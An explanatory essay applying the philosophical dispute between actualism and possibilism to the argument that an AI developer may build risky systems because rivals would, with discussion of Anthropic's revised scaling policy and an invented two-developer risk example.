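# Actualism and possibilism about what others will do: may a developer build risky AI because others would?

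## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

Actualism and possibilism are two views in ethics about how a person's predictable failings affect what that person ought to do. Suppose someone's best available plan has two steps. They could take both, but if they took the first they would skip the second, which would be worse than never starting. Actualists hold that what a person ought to do depends on what would actually happen after each option, including the person's own later failings. Possibilists hold that a person ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action open to them over time, even if they would not complete it. Philosophers have argued about this since the late 1960s, mostly using small cases such as a wedding invitation or a late review.

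The distinction between what people could do and what they would do also matters in arguments about artificial intelligence. Companies and governments that build AI systems they regard as dangerous often defend doing so by predicting that others will build such systems anyway, and with less care. Critics answer that the others could hold back too, where holding back means delaying or not building an AI system that one judges to carry a risk of catastrophe. The strength of that answer depends partly on whether it matters what people could do when everyone knows they won't do it. This differs slightly from the question philosophers usually discuss, because the developer is predicting other people's conduct, while the standard case is about one's own.

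### Professor Procrastinate

Holly Smith, who then published as Holly Goldman, introduced the standard case in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), it goes like this. A graduate student is about to give a paper as a job talk, and someone asks Professor Procrastinate to review it first. There are three possible outcomes, from best to worst:

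1. The professor accepts and writes the review. The student gets a first-rate job offer.
2. The professor declines. The student asks someone else, gets mediocre comments and ends up with a second-rate offer.
3. The professor accepts and does not write the review. The student gets no offer.

The professor can write the review, but if she accepted, she would freely put it off and never write it. Should she accept?

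Actualists compare what would happen under each choice. If she accepts, the student gets nothing, and if she declines, the student gets the second-rate offer, so they conclude that she ought to decline. Possibilists compare the courses she could follow from here on. The best course is to accept and write the review, and accepting is part of that course, so they conclude that she ought to accept. The two sides agree about every fact in the story, including that she could write the review and that she would not. They disagree about whether she should take into account that she would not write it when deciding whether to accept.

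"Could" has to mean a real ability here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a prediction like the one about the professor can also be true because the agent is ignorant, clumsy, or unable to understand the later task, but the literature concentrates on flawed character. If the professor were going to be in a coma next week, she could not both accept and write, so there would be nothing to argue about. We can similarly ask whether any rival developer is choosing to build or has lost the ability to stop.

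According to possibilism, an agent ought to do an act at a given time if and only if she can do it then and it is part of the best set of acts she can perform from that time until the last time she can act. According to the simplest version of actualism, she ought to do the act if and only if she can do it and what would happen if she did it is better than what would happen if she did anything else at that time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this simple version has problems, but it is enough to distinguish the two views.

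The dispute grew out of a puzzle in the logic of "ought". In 1968 Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that utilitarianism contradicts itself once one adds a harmless-looking principle:

O(A & B) → O(A) & O(B)

Under this principle, if someone ought to do both A and B, then they ought to do A and they ought to do B. Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal replied by attaching a time to each act and calling an act permissible when it belongs to the best available set. This was possibilism, though it did not yet have that name. Harold Zellner then gave the example of a lecturer who could drive to campus and teach, but who would skip the class if he drove in. Driving and teaching is the best pair of acts, yet driving would lead to the worst result. A possibilist keeps the principle and says that he ought to drive in, while an actualist who agrees that the pair is best has to give the principle up. The inference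 from "all the developers together ought to hold back" to "this developer ought to hold back" has a similar form but involves several agents, and sounding obvious does not make it more reliable.

This all concerns the objective ought, which is what one ought to do given all the facts, including those one doesn't know. The subjective ought is what one ought to do given one's evidence. If the professor has good reason to believe that she has reformed, but she hasn't, an actualist can say that objectively she ought to decline and subjectively she ought to accept. Most of the literature discusses the objective ought and assumes that there is a fact about what the agent would do, as opposed to what she might do. Actualists and possibilists also disagree about the subjective ought. Developers have to decide using the subjective ought, since nobody at one company knows for certain what another company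 would do. A critic who later learns what the rival had planned may be asking about the objective ought, and the critic and the developer can then reach different conclusions without either being wrong.

### When the failure would be someone else's

Woodard, in *What's wrong with possibilism* (2009), sets up a case with the same structure as Professor Procrastinate. Organisers have asked Smith to help at an important charity event next weekend. It would be best if he accepted and helped, second best if he declined, and worst if he accepted and then did not help. If he accepted, he would not help. Woodard then changes the case so that Smith still makes the first choice but another person, Jones, makes the later one. If Smith goes ahead, Jones could bring about the best outcome but would not, and the result would be the worst outcome. If Smith declines, the result is the second-best outcome.

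In the Jones case, an actualist again says that Smith ought to decline, because actualists ask what would happen whether the later conduct is Smith's own or Jones's. Classical possibilists agree that Smith ought to decline, but they treat the two cases differently. As Woodard explains, they ask how the agent himself could best respond when the later choice is his own, but how the other person would respond when it is someone else's. They therefore don't tell Smith to go ahead just because Jones could do his part.

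Someone who objects to a developer's defence by saying "but your rivals could stop" is relying on possibilism about others, the view that what other people could do, and not only what they would do, bears on what I ought to do now. Rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules it would be best for people in general to follow, hold something like it. This view is independent of classical possibilism, since one can accept either and reject the other. A classical possibilist who judges Professor Procrastinate strictly by what he could do may therefore not object to a developer who takes its rivals' conduct as given.

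Woodard describes the case from the point of view of an observer who knows for certain what Smith would do. He admits that one may wonder whether "he certainly would not" is compatible with "he could". He suggests that one way to avoid this difficulty is to consider cases where the prediction is less than certain, which are the cases developers face anyway.

### The argument for building

With these terms in hand, the developer's defence can go into premises:

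1. Others would build the dangerous system whatever we did.
2. The outcome is worse if they build it without us than if we build it as well.
3. Only what would happen if we built, and what would happen if we did not, bears on whether we may build. What others could do instead does not.
4. So we may build.

The argument's opening premise is that others would build risky AI whatever the first developer did. This is stronger than the prediction that they will build it, because a rival who is on course to build might stop if the first developer stopped. The premise about outcomes needs separate support, since a rival's determination to build does not show that the world gains from having a second builder. Evidence bears on both premises, because they concern how people and machines would behave. The claim that only what would happen matters is a moral one, which evidence about competitors cannot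 establish. It leaves out what others could do and any difference between causing a harm and failing to prevent someone else from causing it.

The argument concludes that a developer may build risky AI, which is easily confused with the stronger claim that it must. On the simple actualist definition, an agent ought to do whatever would have the best result, so a developer is required to build if building would leave the world safer than holding back. That is more than most developers want to claim. It would make holding back wrong, and it would oblige any careful outsider with enough money to join in. A developer who wants only the permission can argue from weaker premises, perhaps that its building would make things no worse and that it is entitled to pursue its own interests. It could not then also present its building as a service to everyone else. Even if nobody is obliged to build dangerous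 AI, building it may still be permissible.

The argument also depends on what building is compared with. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes at length a passage in which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, whose 1986 paper is the best-known statement of actualism, distinguish evaluating options from selecting them. They proposed that we find out whether an agent ought to do an act by comparing it with what the agent would do instead. Ralph Wedgwood objected that this test permits too much. If an act is awful and the agent has a better one available, then surely she ought not to do the awful act, even if she would otherwise do something worse. The 2009 post treats this as a disagreement about what a question means, and perhaps it is, but developers can exploit the ambiguity. "Building is better than holding back" may be true while some other course, such as building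 more slowly or only under outside inspection, is better than both. As it stands, the argument compares only two options, so it can support only a ranking of those two.

### The argument in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put a version of this argument into its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its own systems. The first version, published in September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with the protections each required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside account from the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. When it revised the policy in October 2024, the company restated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

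Anthropic dropped the pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It cites a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on what several developers do and none of them controls it alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others went on without strong ones, the world could end up less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then determine how fast everyone moved, and the more careful ones would no longer be able to study how to make AI safe.

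Anthropic makes most of the numbered argument, in a more guarded form. It treats a race by careless rivals as something that has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for. It writes that a lone pause "could" make the world less safe, while the numbered argument needs "would". It states the moral premise with almost no qualification, saying that what matters from a societal perspective is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole. Its conclusion is weaker than "we may build". Anthropic sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, then says that it cannot commit to doing all of this unilaterally. This does not establish that it may carry on, because a person can sensibly refuse to promise in advance to stop and still be obliged to stop when the time comes.

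The remaining pledge depends on Anthropic's rivals. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safety posture, and delay until it can. An actualist would similarly recommend holding back where the others would not overtake you or would be careful. But these commitments require "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell whether they apply. In the many cases where the evidence is mixed, the policy contains no commitment to delay, so uncertainty counts in favour of going on. Treating uncertainty this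 way is a choice about the subjective ought, and the collective action problem does not by itself justify it.

Anthropic uses the phrase "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that its own systems add relatively little risk, given the risk that other developers' systems pose anyway. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument to proceed, it requires itself to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how it used the comparison in its reasoning, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to alert the public and press for regulation. Where the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anyone checking the predictions in a particular case would start with these disclosures.

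Anthropic (2026) gives a somewhat different mix of reasons in the post announcing the change. Its tests for dangerous capabilities had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", unable to show that the risk was low or that it was high, which weakened the public case for joint action. The political climate was against regulation. The safeguards that the old policy implied for later models might also be impossible for one company to achieve. On this point the post cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which describes its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

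That last reason sounds like an appeal to inability, and if Anthropic could not comply, the question of what it ought to do would be quite different. But under the old pledge, a company that could not protect its models could still comply by stopping work on more capable ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the new version, writes in his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he sees no plausible path to that degree of security in the time he expects to be available, except by pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect. He argues that slowing down like this would not be a good idea for Anthropic, largely because of what others would do. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a unilateral pause as an opportunity. The appeal to inability therefore depends on a prediction about rivals.

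Karnofsky would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause or slowdown looked like an alternative. He also shows that the argument is older than the 2026 policy. In 2023 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a proposal for policies of this kind that included an escape clause. If a developer believed that other developers' continued progress posed unacceptably high risks, and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, it might in some scenarios continue too. But it would have to state openly that its own work was no longer safe and answer for the decision. Karnofsky now thinks the clause was based on too optimistic a view of how well tests would reveal the danger. He adds that Anthropic's policy had always allowed for revision if other developers did not follow similar commitments, though he accepts that the company gave the impression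 of a firmer promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, repeats the passage about the collective action problem nearly word for word. It adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in cases that its written commitments do not cover. Anthropic (2026) had added a clarification to this effect in April, saying that it had always been free to pause whenever it thought fit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. At the end of November he announced that the company was pausing the general release of new advanced models and moving the early training of its next one from November to January, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. A developer can evidently accept the argument and still delay by six weeks. The premises do not specify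 how long a delay has to be before it leaves the field to someone worse, and a six-week pause and a three-year one may deserve different answers.

Governments can make the same argument about a rival state, saying that a slowdown at home would hand the lead to a country that takes less care. This is worth considering because the gap is short. Amodei puts American models generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*. By Anthropic's account, American policy has shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, but a government that wants to compete is not yet making this argument. It must also grant that the systems are dangerous and claim that its rival's would be worse. A government is also less able than a company to claim that others would build "whatever we did", because it can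 pass laws that bind every developer on its territory and can negotiate with the other state. If an American company predicts that its American competitors would build regardless, its own government could prevent that.

### Two developers

In this invented example, a careful developer and its rival can each build a powerful AI system or hold back. The figures, which are also made up, are the chance of catastrophe in each case.

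| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer holds back | 2% | 14% |
| Careful developer builds | 8% | 10% |

The safest result by far comes when both hold back. But if the rival is going to build, it is better for the careful developer to build too, because that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 14% to 10%. This might be for the reasons Anthropic gives, that a careful company at the frontier can do safety research and stops the least careful from setting the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the related point that where many actors can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. Both figures for cases where the careful developer builds assume that it stays careful.

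Suppose the rival would build whatever the careful developer did. The example then has the same structure as Professor Procrastinate. The developer's holding back corresponds to accepting the review, and the rival's holding back corresponds to writing it. The best outcome, 2%, requires both. The middle outcome, 10%, comes from building, just as the student gets a second-rate offer if the professor declines. The worst, 14%, comes from taking the first step of the best plan when the second step will not follow. The 8% outcome matters only if the prediction about the rival is wrong, and it has no counterpart in the professor's story, where declining settles the outcome.

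An actualist compares the 10% risk of catastrophe if the careful developer builds with the 14% risk if it holds back, and concludes that it ought to build. A classical possibilist agrees, because the 2% outcome also requires a step that only the other developer can take. A possibilist about others will say that the 2% outcome still matters to the decision, since the two developers could reach it together and the careful developer's part is to hold back. This leaves open how much that outcome should weigh against the four percentage points of added risk from holding back.

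The figures also affect whether the careful developer may build or must build. With 14% in the top right corner, an actualist who thinks that one ought always to do what is best must say that building is required. If that figure were 10%, the careful developer's choice would make no difference to the risk once the rival builds. The developer could then claim at most that it is permitted to build, and could no longer claim that building makes anyone safer.

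What a developer objectively ought to do can also differ from what it subjectively ought to do. Suppose the rival would in fact build, but the careful developer's evidence makes this only 50% likely, whatever the developer does. On that evidence, building carries a risk of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 8% = 9%, and holding back carries a risk of 0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × 2% = 8%. The developer therefore subjectively ought to hold back, although it objectively ought to build, because the rival would build and holding back would then carry a 14% risk rather than 10%. A developer does not show that it decided well just by pointing to what its rival turned out to be planning.

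The rival, by contrast, makes the world safer by stopping, whatever the careful developer does. If the careful developer holds back, the rival can lower the risk from 14% to 2% by holding back too. If the careful developer builds, the rival can still lower it from 10% to 8%. So the rival must be building for some other reason, such as profit or power, or because it disagrees about the risk. Judged by the risk alone, the careful developer also does better to hold back if the rival does. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better for itself by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected. Karnofsky likewise denies that the real situation is a prisoner's dilemma. But a real rival may well believe that it is the careful one, and may be making the same argument with the roles reversed. If both are wrong about the other, they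 both build and miss the chance to lower the risk to 2%.

The assumption that the careful developer will stay careful is also a prediction about the developer's own conduct. Karnofsky writes that he does not believe any frontier AI company, which includes his own employer, will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. If a company would start out careful but cut corners once a competitor caught up, the 10% figure no longer describes what would happen if it built the AI. The company is then in the professor's position, because its own likely failings have to be taken into account.

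## Ask whether the predicted failure is your own

A developer that says "others would build it anyway" is often predicting its own conduct as well. Similarly, a government that expects AI companies to race may be assuming that it will not stop them. Classical possibilists treat a prediction of one's own failure very differently from a prediction of a rival's.

### Where one's own conduct ends

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Zimmerman, one of the main defenders of possibilism, holds that what matters is what the agent can control. This suggests that we can tell whether a predicted failure is the agent's own by identifying who is deciding now, then asking which later acts would be up to that same person or body. The answer may change with the decision-maker even when everyone predicts the same event.

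Suppose an engineer expects her company to skip safety tests next year to keep up with a competitor. She controls whether she works on the system, what she reports to her managers and whether she resigns, but someone else will decide about the tests. The predicted failure is therefore other people's conduct from her point of view, but it is the company's own failure, even if a new chief executive makes the decision. If the project could not go ahead without her, a classical possibilist could say that the company ought to build the system, because it could do so carefully, and that she ought to refuse to help, because it would not. These two claims are consistent because the engineer and the company control different things.

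A government can bind the developers on its territory, so when it predicts that they will build dangerous systems, it is partly predicting its own failure to pass or enforce a law against this. The failure may not be its own if companies move abroad or work in secret. A president who wants a law may also face a legislature that refuses to pass one. The president could then truthfully say that others will block the law, though the government as a whole could not.

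For an alliance of states, even more of the predicted failures count as its own. If the allies can make decisions together and one member breaks ranks, that is a failure of the alliance, but to each of the other members it is someone else's failure. Whether such a group is an agent with obligations of its own is a separate question. So when someone says "we have no choice, because they will build it," it matters who "we" are. A minister may speak for a department in one sentence and for the country in the next, and the department has far fewer options than the country.

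It is also unclear whether a company should regard itself in five years' time, with different owners and staff, as someone else. Derek Baker, in *Knowing Yourself—And Giving Up on Your Own Agency in the Process*, considers a similar idea about people, drawn from Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. On this view, a man with a bad temper could treat his later self as an unpleasant stranger and keep him away from others. Baker prefers a different view, partly because this one would make prudence a kind of morality, and we judge imprudence and wrongdoing differently. The idea is less far-fetched for organisations, since their members change. But a company that signs ten-year contracts commits itself to what it will do in year five, so it can hardly treat that conduct as someone else's.

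### How actualists take account of one's own failings

The simplest version of actualism compares what would happen after each option, without saying how much an option may include. Holly Goldman showed in 1976 that this can lead to obligations that cannot both be met. In her example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Jones can go to the office or stay at home to prepare her lectures. If she went in, she could attend a faculty meeting and vote for a language requirement, which would be best. But she would actually talk to a student and discourage the student from seeking psychiatric help, which would be worst. Staying at home comes in between. If "go in, attend and vote" counts as one option, Jones ought to take it. If "go in" counts as an option by itself, she ought to stay at home, because of what she would do at the office.

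Goldman started with what the agent can do immediately. Jones compares going in with staying at home, given what she would do afterwards, and finds that she ought to stay. She then chooses among her options at home in the same way, and so on. She never considers whether to vote, because she could vote only if she went in, and she has already ruled that out. Jordan Howard Sobel independently reached a similar view. He considered whole lives, meaning everything a person might do from now on, and called a life securable if something she can do right now would lead to her living it. Her obligations come from the best securable life. Nothing Jones can do this morning would lead to her voting, so she has no obligation to vote.

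Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter kept both conflicting conclusions. They held that what someone ought to do depends on which set of options is being considered. Among whole courses of action, Jones ought to go in and vote, but between going in and staying at home, she ought to stay. They thought conflicting recommendations were a problem only if they came from the same set. A developer that would be careless if it built could likewise reason that it ought to build carefully when the options are building carefully, building carelessly and holding back, but ought to hold back when the options are just building and holding back.

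Critics complain that nobody can meet both obligations. Jackson and Pargetter replied that Jones can still avoid violating either. If she went in and voted, it would no longer be true that going in leads to the worst outcome, and her obligation to stay at home would disappear. This reply works logically, but Jones still has to decide what to do this morning. *Actualism Has Control Issues* (Cohen and Timmerman 2016) points out that there may be nothing an agent can now intend that would lead her to meet all her obligations, and actualism does not tell her which has priority.

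Baker also objects with an example in which Bob has just lost a tennis match. Bob ought to shake his opponent's hand, and he could do so peacefully, but if he went up to the net he would hit him. One guru tells Bob to walk away, and a sterner one tells him to shake hands without violence. On Jackson and Pargetter's account, both gurus are right and they are not disagreeing. Baker can only hear them as disagreeing, and it is hard to see how Bob could hear them differently. A board would also think it had received conflicting advice if its chief scientist said "build carefully" and its auditor said "don't build."

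### How possibilists set them aside

In 1986, Fred Feldman stated possibilism in terms of possible worlds. An agent ought to bring something about if it happens in one of the worlds still open to her and no open world without it is as good. So she ought to accept a task if she accepts it in all of the best worlds open to her, even if she would in fact neglect it. Zimmerman has developed versions of this that do not assume consequentialism, and one that ranks acts by their expected value, for people who don't know how their acts will turn out. But he still ranks what the agent can intentionally do, whether or not she would do it. A possibilist developer can therefore allow for uncertainty about its rivals while ignoring the chance that it will itself behave badly.

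The main objection to possibilism is that it can require an act that will lead to the worst possible outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a version of Professor Procrastinate in which the student receives no job offers and commits suicide. Possibilists still say that the professor ought to accept the review, however terrible the result. *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009), a blog post defending actualism, mentions a case where possibilists would say that a morally imperfect person ought to accept a deal that will almost certainly end in the torture and death of millions. The stakes in arguments about dangerous AI are closer to those in this case than to those of a late review.

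Possibilists reply by distinguishing unconditional from conditional obligations. Unconditionally, the professor ought to accept and write the review, but given that she would not write it, she ought to decline. Patricia Greenspan and Zimmerman see nothing wrong with an unconditional obligation that would lead to disaster if one acted on it. This distinction makes possibilism easier to accept but less useful as a guide to what to do today. A professor who knows she would not write the review, and has to answer the invitation now, would presumably act on the conditional obligation and decline, as the actualist recommends.

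Critics have also argued that a friend who knew the professor would never write the review ought to tell her to decline, which suggests that she ought to decline. Feldman and Erik Carlson answered that the friend, too, ought to do the best he can. He cannot get her to write the review, so the best he can do is get her to decline, even if that means giving false advice. Feldman compared this to advising a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depended on the child turning right, we should not tell him to turn right.

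*Portmore on Possibilism* answers with a version of the case in which no one gives advice. A well-meaning spectator who knew the professor's flaws and said nothing would still be exasperated to watch her accept. This is a better objection, because a silent spectator has no reason to be insincere. Possibilists could reply that the spectator is exasperated by the neglect to come, but the professor has not neglected anything yet, and accepting already looks like a mistake.

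The possibilists' reply about advice also applies to regulators and auditors, who are in the friend's position. A developer's later conduct is not the regulator's own, so even a possibilist regulator should decide whether to license the developer based on what the developer would do. A developer could therefore use possibilism to decide whether to build, but it could not expect anyone else to permit it on the same grounds.

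Possibilists also have trouble with cases where nobody else's interests are at stake. Woodard describes a nervous flier who could board a plane but would not, so it seems foolish for her to buy a ticket. Zimmerman accepts that possibilists should treat her like the professor, because she has the same control over her actions. That is consistent, but it means she ought to buy a ticket she will waste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who work on rational choice have had mixed intuitions about such cases, so the example may not persuade everyone.

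### Whether actualists excuse too much

According to actualists, the professor has no obligation to accept because she is unreliable, while a reliable colleague with the same invitation would have to accept and write. Possibilists object that this excuses people from obligations because they have a bad character. Baker gives a higher-stakes example, adapted from one by Jennie Louise. Sarah can prevent an explosion at a power plant by holding down a lever, but there is a spider on it. She is able to hold on despite her fear, but she would choose to let go and run, and everyone would die. If she instead sounds the alarm and leaves at once, half the people will survive. Baker thinks that Sarah cannot justify letting half her co-workers die by saying that she would otherwise have chosen to let them all die.

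Actualists have two replies. *Portmore on Possibilism* points out that if someone can get rid of a vice now without sacrificing anything comparable, actualists will say he should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that possibilists excuse people too, in different cases. Apathetic Andy can spend this evening playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer. Either way, he can give his spare money to charity tomorrow, but he would do so only if he had read Singer. Possibilists let him play, because he could still give the money, whereas actualists say he has to read.

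Andy's case seems closer than Sarah's to what a company faces. A developer that knows it tends to cut corners can spend money now to make that harder, for instance by giving outside inspectors the power to stop a launch. Actualists have a straightforward reason to demand this, but a possibilist may see no need for it if the developer could do equally well by not cutting corners later.

In a more disturbing example from possibilists, a murderer who kills one person today will kill no one tomorrow. Otherwise he will kill ten people tomorrow, although he could refrain on both days. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill one person today. Jackson and Pargetter can add that doing so would violate his obligation to kill no one on either day, but Goldman's 1976 view and Sobel's view rule this out.

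*Portmore on Possibilism* accepts the actualist conclusion in a milder case, taken from the philosopher Douglas Portmore. Angry Tony will beat his son later unless he lets off steam now by slapping Valerie. The post argues that Tony cannot now choose to hit no one, because the choice about his son comes later, so he should slap Valerie. He would still owe her restitution, and he ought not to hit his son when the later choice comes. Portmore replied in the comments that we can sometimes control our later conduct now, and that it is absurd to tell Tony to slap Valerie if he could decide today to reform and would then hit nobody. His opponent agreed that Tony should then reform. The case is harder if Tony would beat his son whatever he decided today.

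A company might use the same argument, saying that if it did not release a risky model this year, it would panic next year and release a much riskier one. If that is true, and nothing the company could do now would prevent it, actualists have to accept the argument. But the company benefits if people believe the prediction, and it has more power than anyone else to make it false. Outsiders should ask for unusually good evidence before accepting the prediction.

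Baker thinks that neither side can win by producing examples like these, because common sense contains three principles that conflict:

1. If being in some situation would lead you to do wrong, you have decisive moral reason to avoid it, unless avoiding it means giving up something more important.
2. If you have decisive moral reason to do something, you are justified in doing it.
3. You cannot justify a wrong by saying that you would otherwise have freely done something worse.

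Possibilists reject the first and actualists reject the third. Both views lead to something that sounds absurd, so the absurdity of one is not much evidence for the other. Baker concludes that we probably have to change how we think about self-control.

### Securitism

Cohen and Timmerman argue that actualists rely on a distinction with no moral importance. In their example, Suzy, a sadistic doctor, can cure Sid completely with two shots of one drug, or give him half as many years of life with two shots of another. If she does anything else, he dies. Suzy is going to give him nothing. If she gave the first shot of the partial cure, she would give the second, but if she started the complete cure, she would stop after one shot. Actualists conclude that she ought to start the partial cure. They disregard that she will give no shot now, yet rely on the fact that she would not finish the complete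 cure later, although she has the same control over both.

A developer's decision has the same structure. No actualist would accept the developer's argument that it ought to build because it is going to build anyway. Nor could a government deciding whether to regulate cite its own expected refusal as a reason not to. But actualists do let a developer or government base this year's decision partly on a prediction of its own conduct next year, even if it could settle that conduct today. Securitists try to remove this inconsistency by taking a person's later failings as given only if she cannot now ensure that she will avoid them.

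Goldman took the first step in 1978, with an example about driving. Jones is behind a slow truck in a tunnel. Changing lanes would be illegal and would disrupt traffic, though less badly if she accelerated as she did it. She is in fact going to change lanes without accelerating. It seems that she ought to accelerate, since she is going to change lanes, and that she ought not to change lanes, since she is not going to accelerate. But if she accelerated and stayed in her lane, she would hit the truck. Goldman concluded that we should not take as given anything the agent is freely doing at the same moment. We should compare complete combinations of actions, and the best one is to stay in lane without accelerating.

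Goldman proposed that a person is now able to do something later if and only if she would do it if she now wanted to. A person ought to follow the best complete course of action that she is able to follow in this sense, and so she ought to do each part of it. If Professor Procrastinate would put the review off whatever she resolved today, she ought to decline. But if she would fail only because she would accept without meaning to write, and a sincere decision today would get the review written, she ought to accept.

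Portmore held in 2011 that a course of action is open to someone if she would follow it given some set of intentions and also some set of permissible beliefs and desires. Suppose that at two o'clock only an irrational belief that his life depends on it could ensure that Doug eats a healthy meal at six instead of pizza. He has no duty to believe that, so at two o'clock he has no duty to eat the healthy meal. Portmore also allows that we can secure something without being able to intend every step. A student can secure a PhD even though she can't yet intend to write about ideas she hasn't studied. Similarly, a developer would not need to know now which safety methods it will use in three years, as long as its present plans would lead it to use them.

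Jacob Ross, in 2012, worried about obligations that change over time. In a case like one of his, Sally has an excellent character, but kidnappers are going to corrupt her. In five years she will still be able to refrain from killing, but nothing she resolves now would ensure that she does. She can now ensure only that she kills one person rather than two. Portmore's view implies that she now ought to kill one person in five years, but that when the time comes she ought to kill nobody. Ross proposed instead that at every moment a person ought to do the best she can at that moment, taking as given only what is not up to her then. On his view, Sally is never obligated to kill. Other securitists can reply that this concedes too much to possibilism, since she can do nothing now to prevent the killing. But Ross's view seems better suited to institutions, where a board's successors still ought to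 behave well even if the board can ensure only that they behave badly rather than terribly.

Under securitism, a person whose vices are too strong for any present resolution to overcome still escapes obligations that a better person would have. Cohen and Timmerman think that Portmore and Ross also make the opposite mistake of expecting too much, because we cannot change our beliefs and desires just by deciding to. In their version of one of Ross's examples, General Ripper can press a button at 12:01 and again at 12:02. If he presses it both times, nothing happens. If he never presses it, an innocent man gets an electric shock. If he presses it only once, the man gets the shock and the world is destroyed. Ripper wants the man to suffer, so whatever he intends at noon, he will not press the button at 12:02. With decent desires he would press it both times, so Portmore and Ross have to say that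 he ought to press it at 12:01, even though the world would be destroyed if he did.

Cohen and Timmerman's alternative counts only what a person's intentions would bring about given the desires he actually has. On this view, Ripper should leave the button alone. They offer it as the best form of actualism but don't endorse it, preferring a view with two kinds of "ought". The Ripper case is still a useful warning about organisations. Even if a company would be careful with a better safety culture, that does little to show that it ought to enter the race if it can't acquire that culture before the race begins.

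### When it is open what one will do

So far the argument has assumed that there is a fact about what each person would do. Cohen and Timmerman deny this in a later paper, *Probabilism*. They argue that acting freely means settling a question that nothing has settled yet. If it were already true that Jones will do something tomorrow, the question would be settled today and her act would not be free. They conclude that there are no truths about what people will freely do, or would freely do in other circumstances, only chances between zero and one. On their view, an agent ought to take the first step with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its chance.

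Their examples concern Stella, who can give Bob two injections that together would cure him, though the first alone would harm him. If a single injection would kill Bob and the cure is only slightly better than leaving him ill, Stella should not start unless she is very likely to finish. If Bob will die tomorrow without the cure, she has little to lose by starting. Actualists would tell her not to start in either case if she would not finish, and possibilists would tell her to start in both. Most people's judgements probably change with the stakes, and this proposal explains why. Whether she ought to start depends on the stakes and on how likely she would be to give the second injection, but not on how likely she is to give the first.

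The proposal requires that determinism is false and that the future does not yet exist, and both claims are controversial. A developer doesn't need either claim, because it is asking what it subjectively ought to do, and it is uncertain about its own later conduct whether or not there is already a fact about what it will do.

Baker reaches a similar position by suggesting that we treat self-control as a skill that people don't always exercise successfully. Bob is then free to try to stay calm at the net and might succeed, but he might also fail, so walking away avoids a real risk. We may still blame him if he fails, because blame encourages people to improve their self-control. Companies plausibly work the same way. Managers can adopt rules and appoint people to enforce them, and employees will sometimes follow the rules under pressure.

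### If the careful developer would cut corners

In the two-developer example, suppose again that the rival will build no matter what the careful developer does. The risk of catastrophe is 14% if the careful developer holds back and 10% if it builds and stays careful. Now suppose that if it built, it would cut corners to keep up with the rival, raising the risk to 18%.

An actualist compares 18% with 14% and concludes that the developer ought to hold back. A classical possibilist compares 10% with 14% and concludes that it ought to build, because it could stay careful. Both take the rival's conduct as given. A developer that says "they would race, but we could be careful" is therefore reasoning as a classical possibilist. This position is consistent and has serious defenders, but if this developer acted on it, the risk would be 18%, the highest in the example. The worst-outcome objection therefore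 applies here too, with a catastrophe at stake instead of a job offer.

For securitists, whether the developer ought to build depends on whether it could do anything today that would keep it careful. Suppose it could keep itself careful by giving outside inspectors the power to halt its training runs, without reducing safety. The comparison is then between 10% and 14%, and the developer ought to build, but only with the inspectors in place. If it would evade or dismiss any inspectors it appointed, and nothing else it could decide now would help, it ought to hold back.

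A developer that is unsure about itself can use probabilities. If *p* is the chance that it would cut corners, the risk from building is

(1 − *p*) × 10% + *p* × 18% = 10% + 8% × *p*

Building carries less risk than the 14% from holding back only if *p*, the chance of cutting corners, is below one half. At 25%, building carries a 12% risk and is better than holding back, but at 60% it carries a 14.8% risk and is worse.

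The less a developer can trust itself to stay careful, the more certain it also has to be that its rival will build before it can justify building. Suppose that the developer would be tempted to cut corners only if the rival was building too, so that the risk stays at 8% if the developer builds alone and 2% if neither builds. If the developer was certain to stay careful, building would be safer whenever the rival was more than 60% likely to build. With a 25% chance of cutting corners, that threshold would rise to 75%. With a 50% chance, building would not be safer even if the rival was certain to build. These thresholds depend on invented figures, but they would still rise with the chance of cutting corners if the figures were different.

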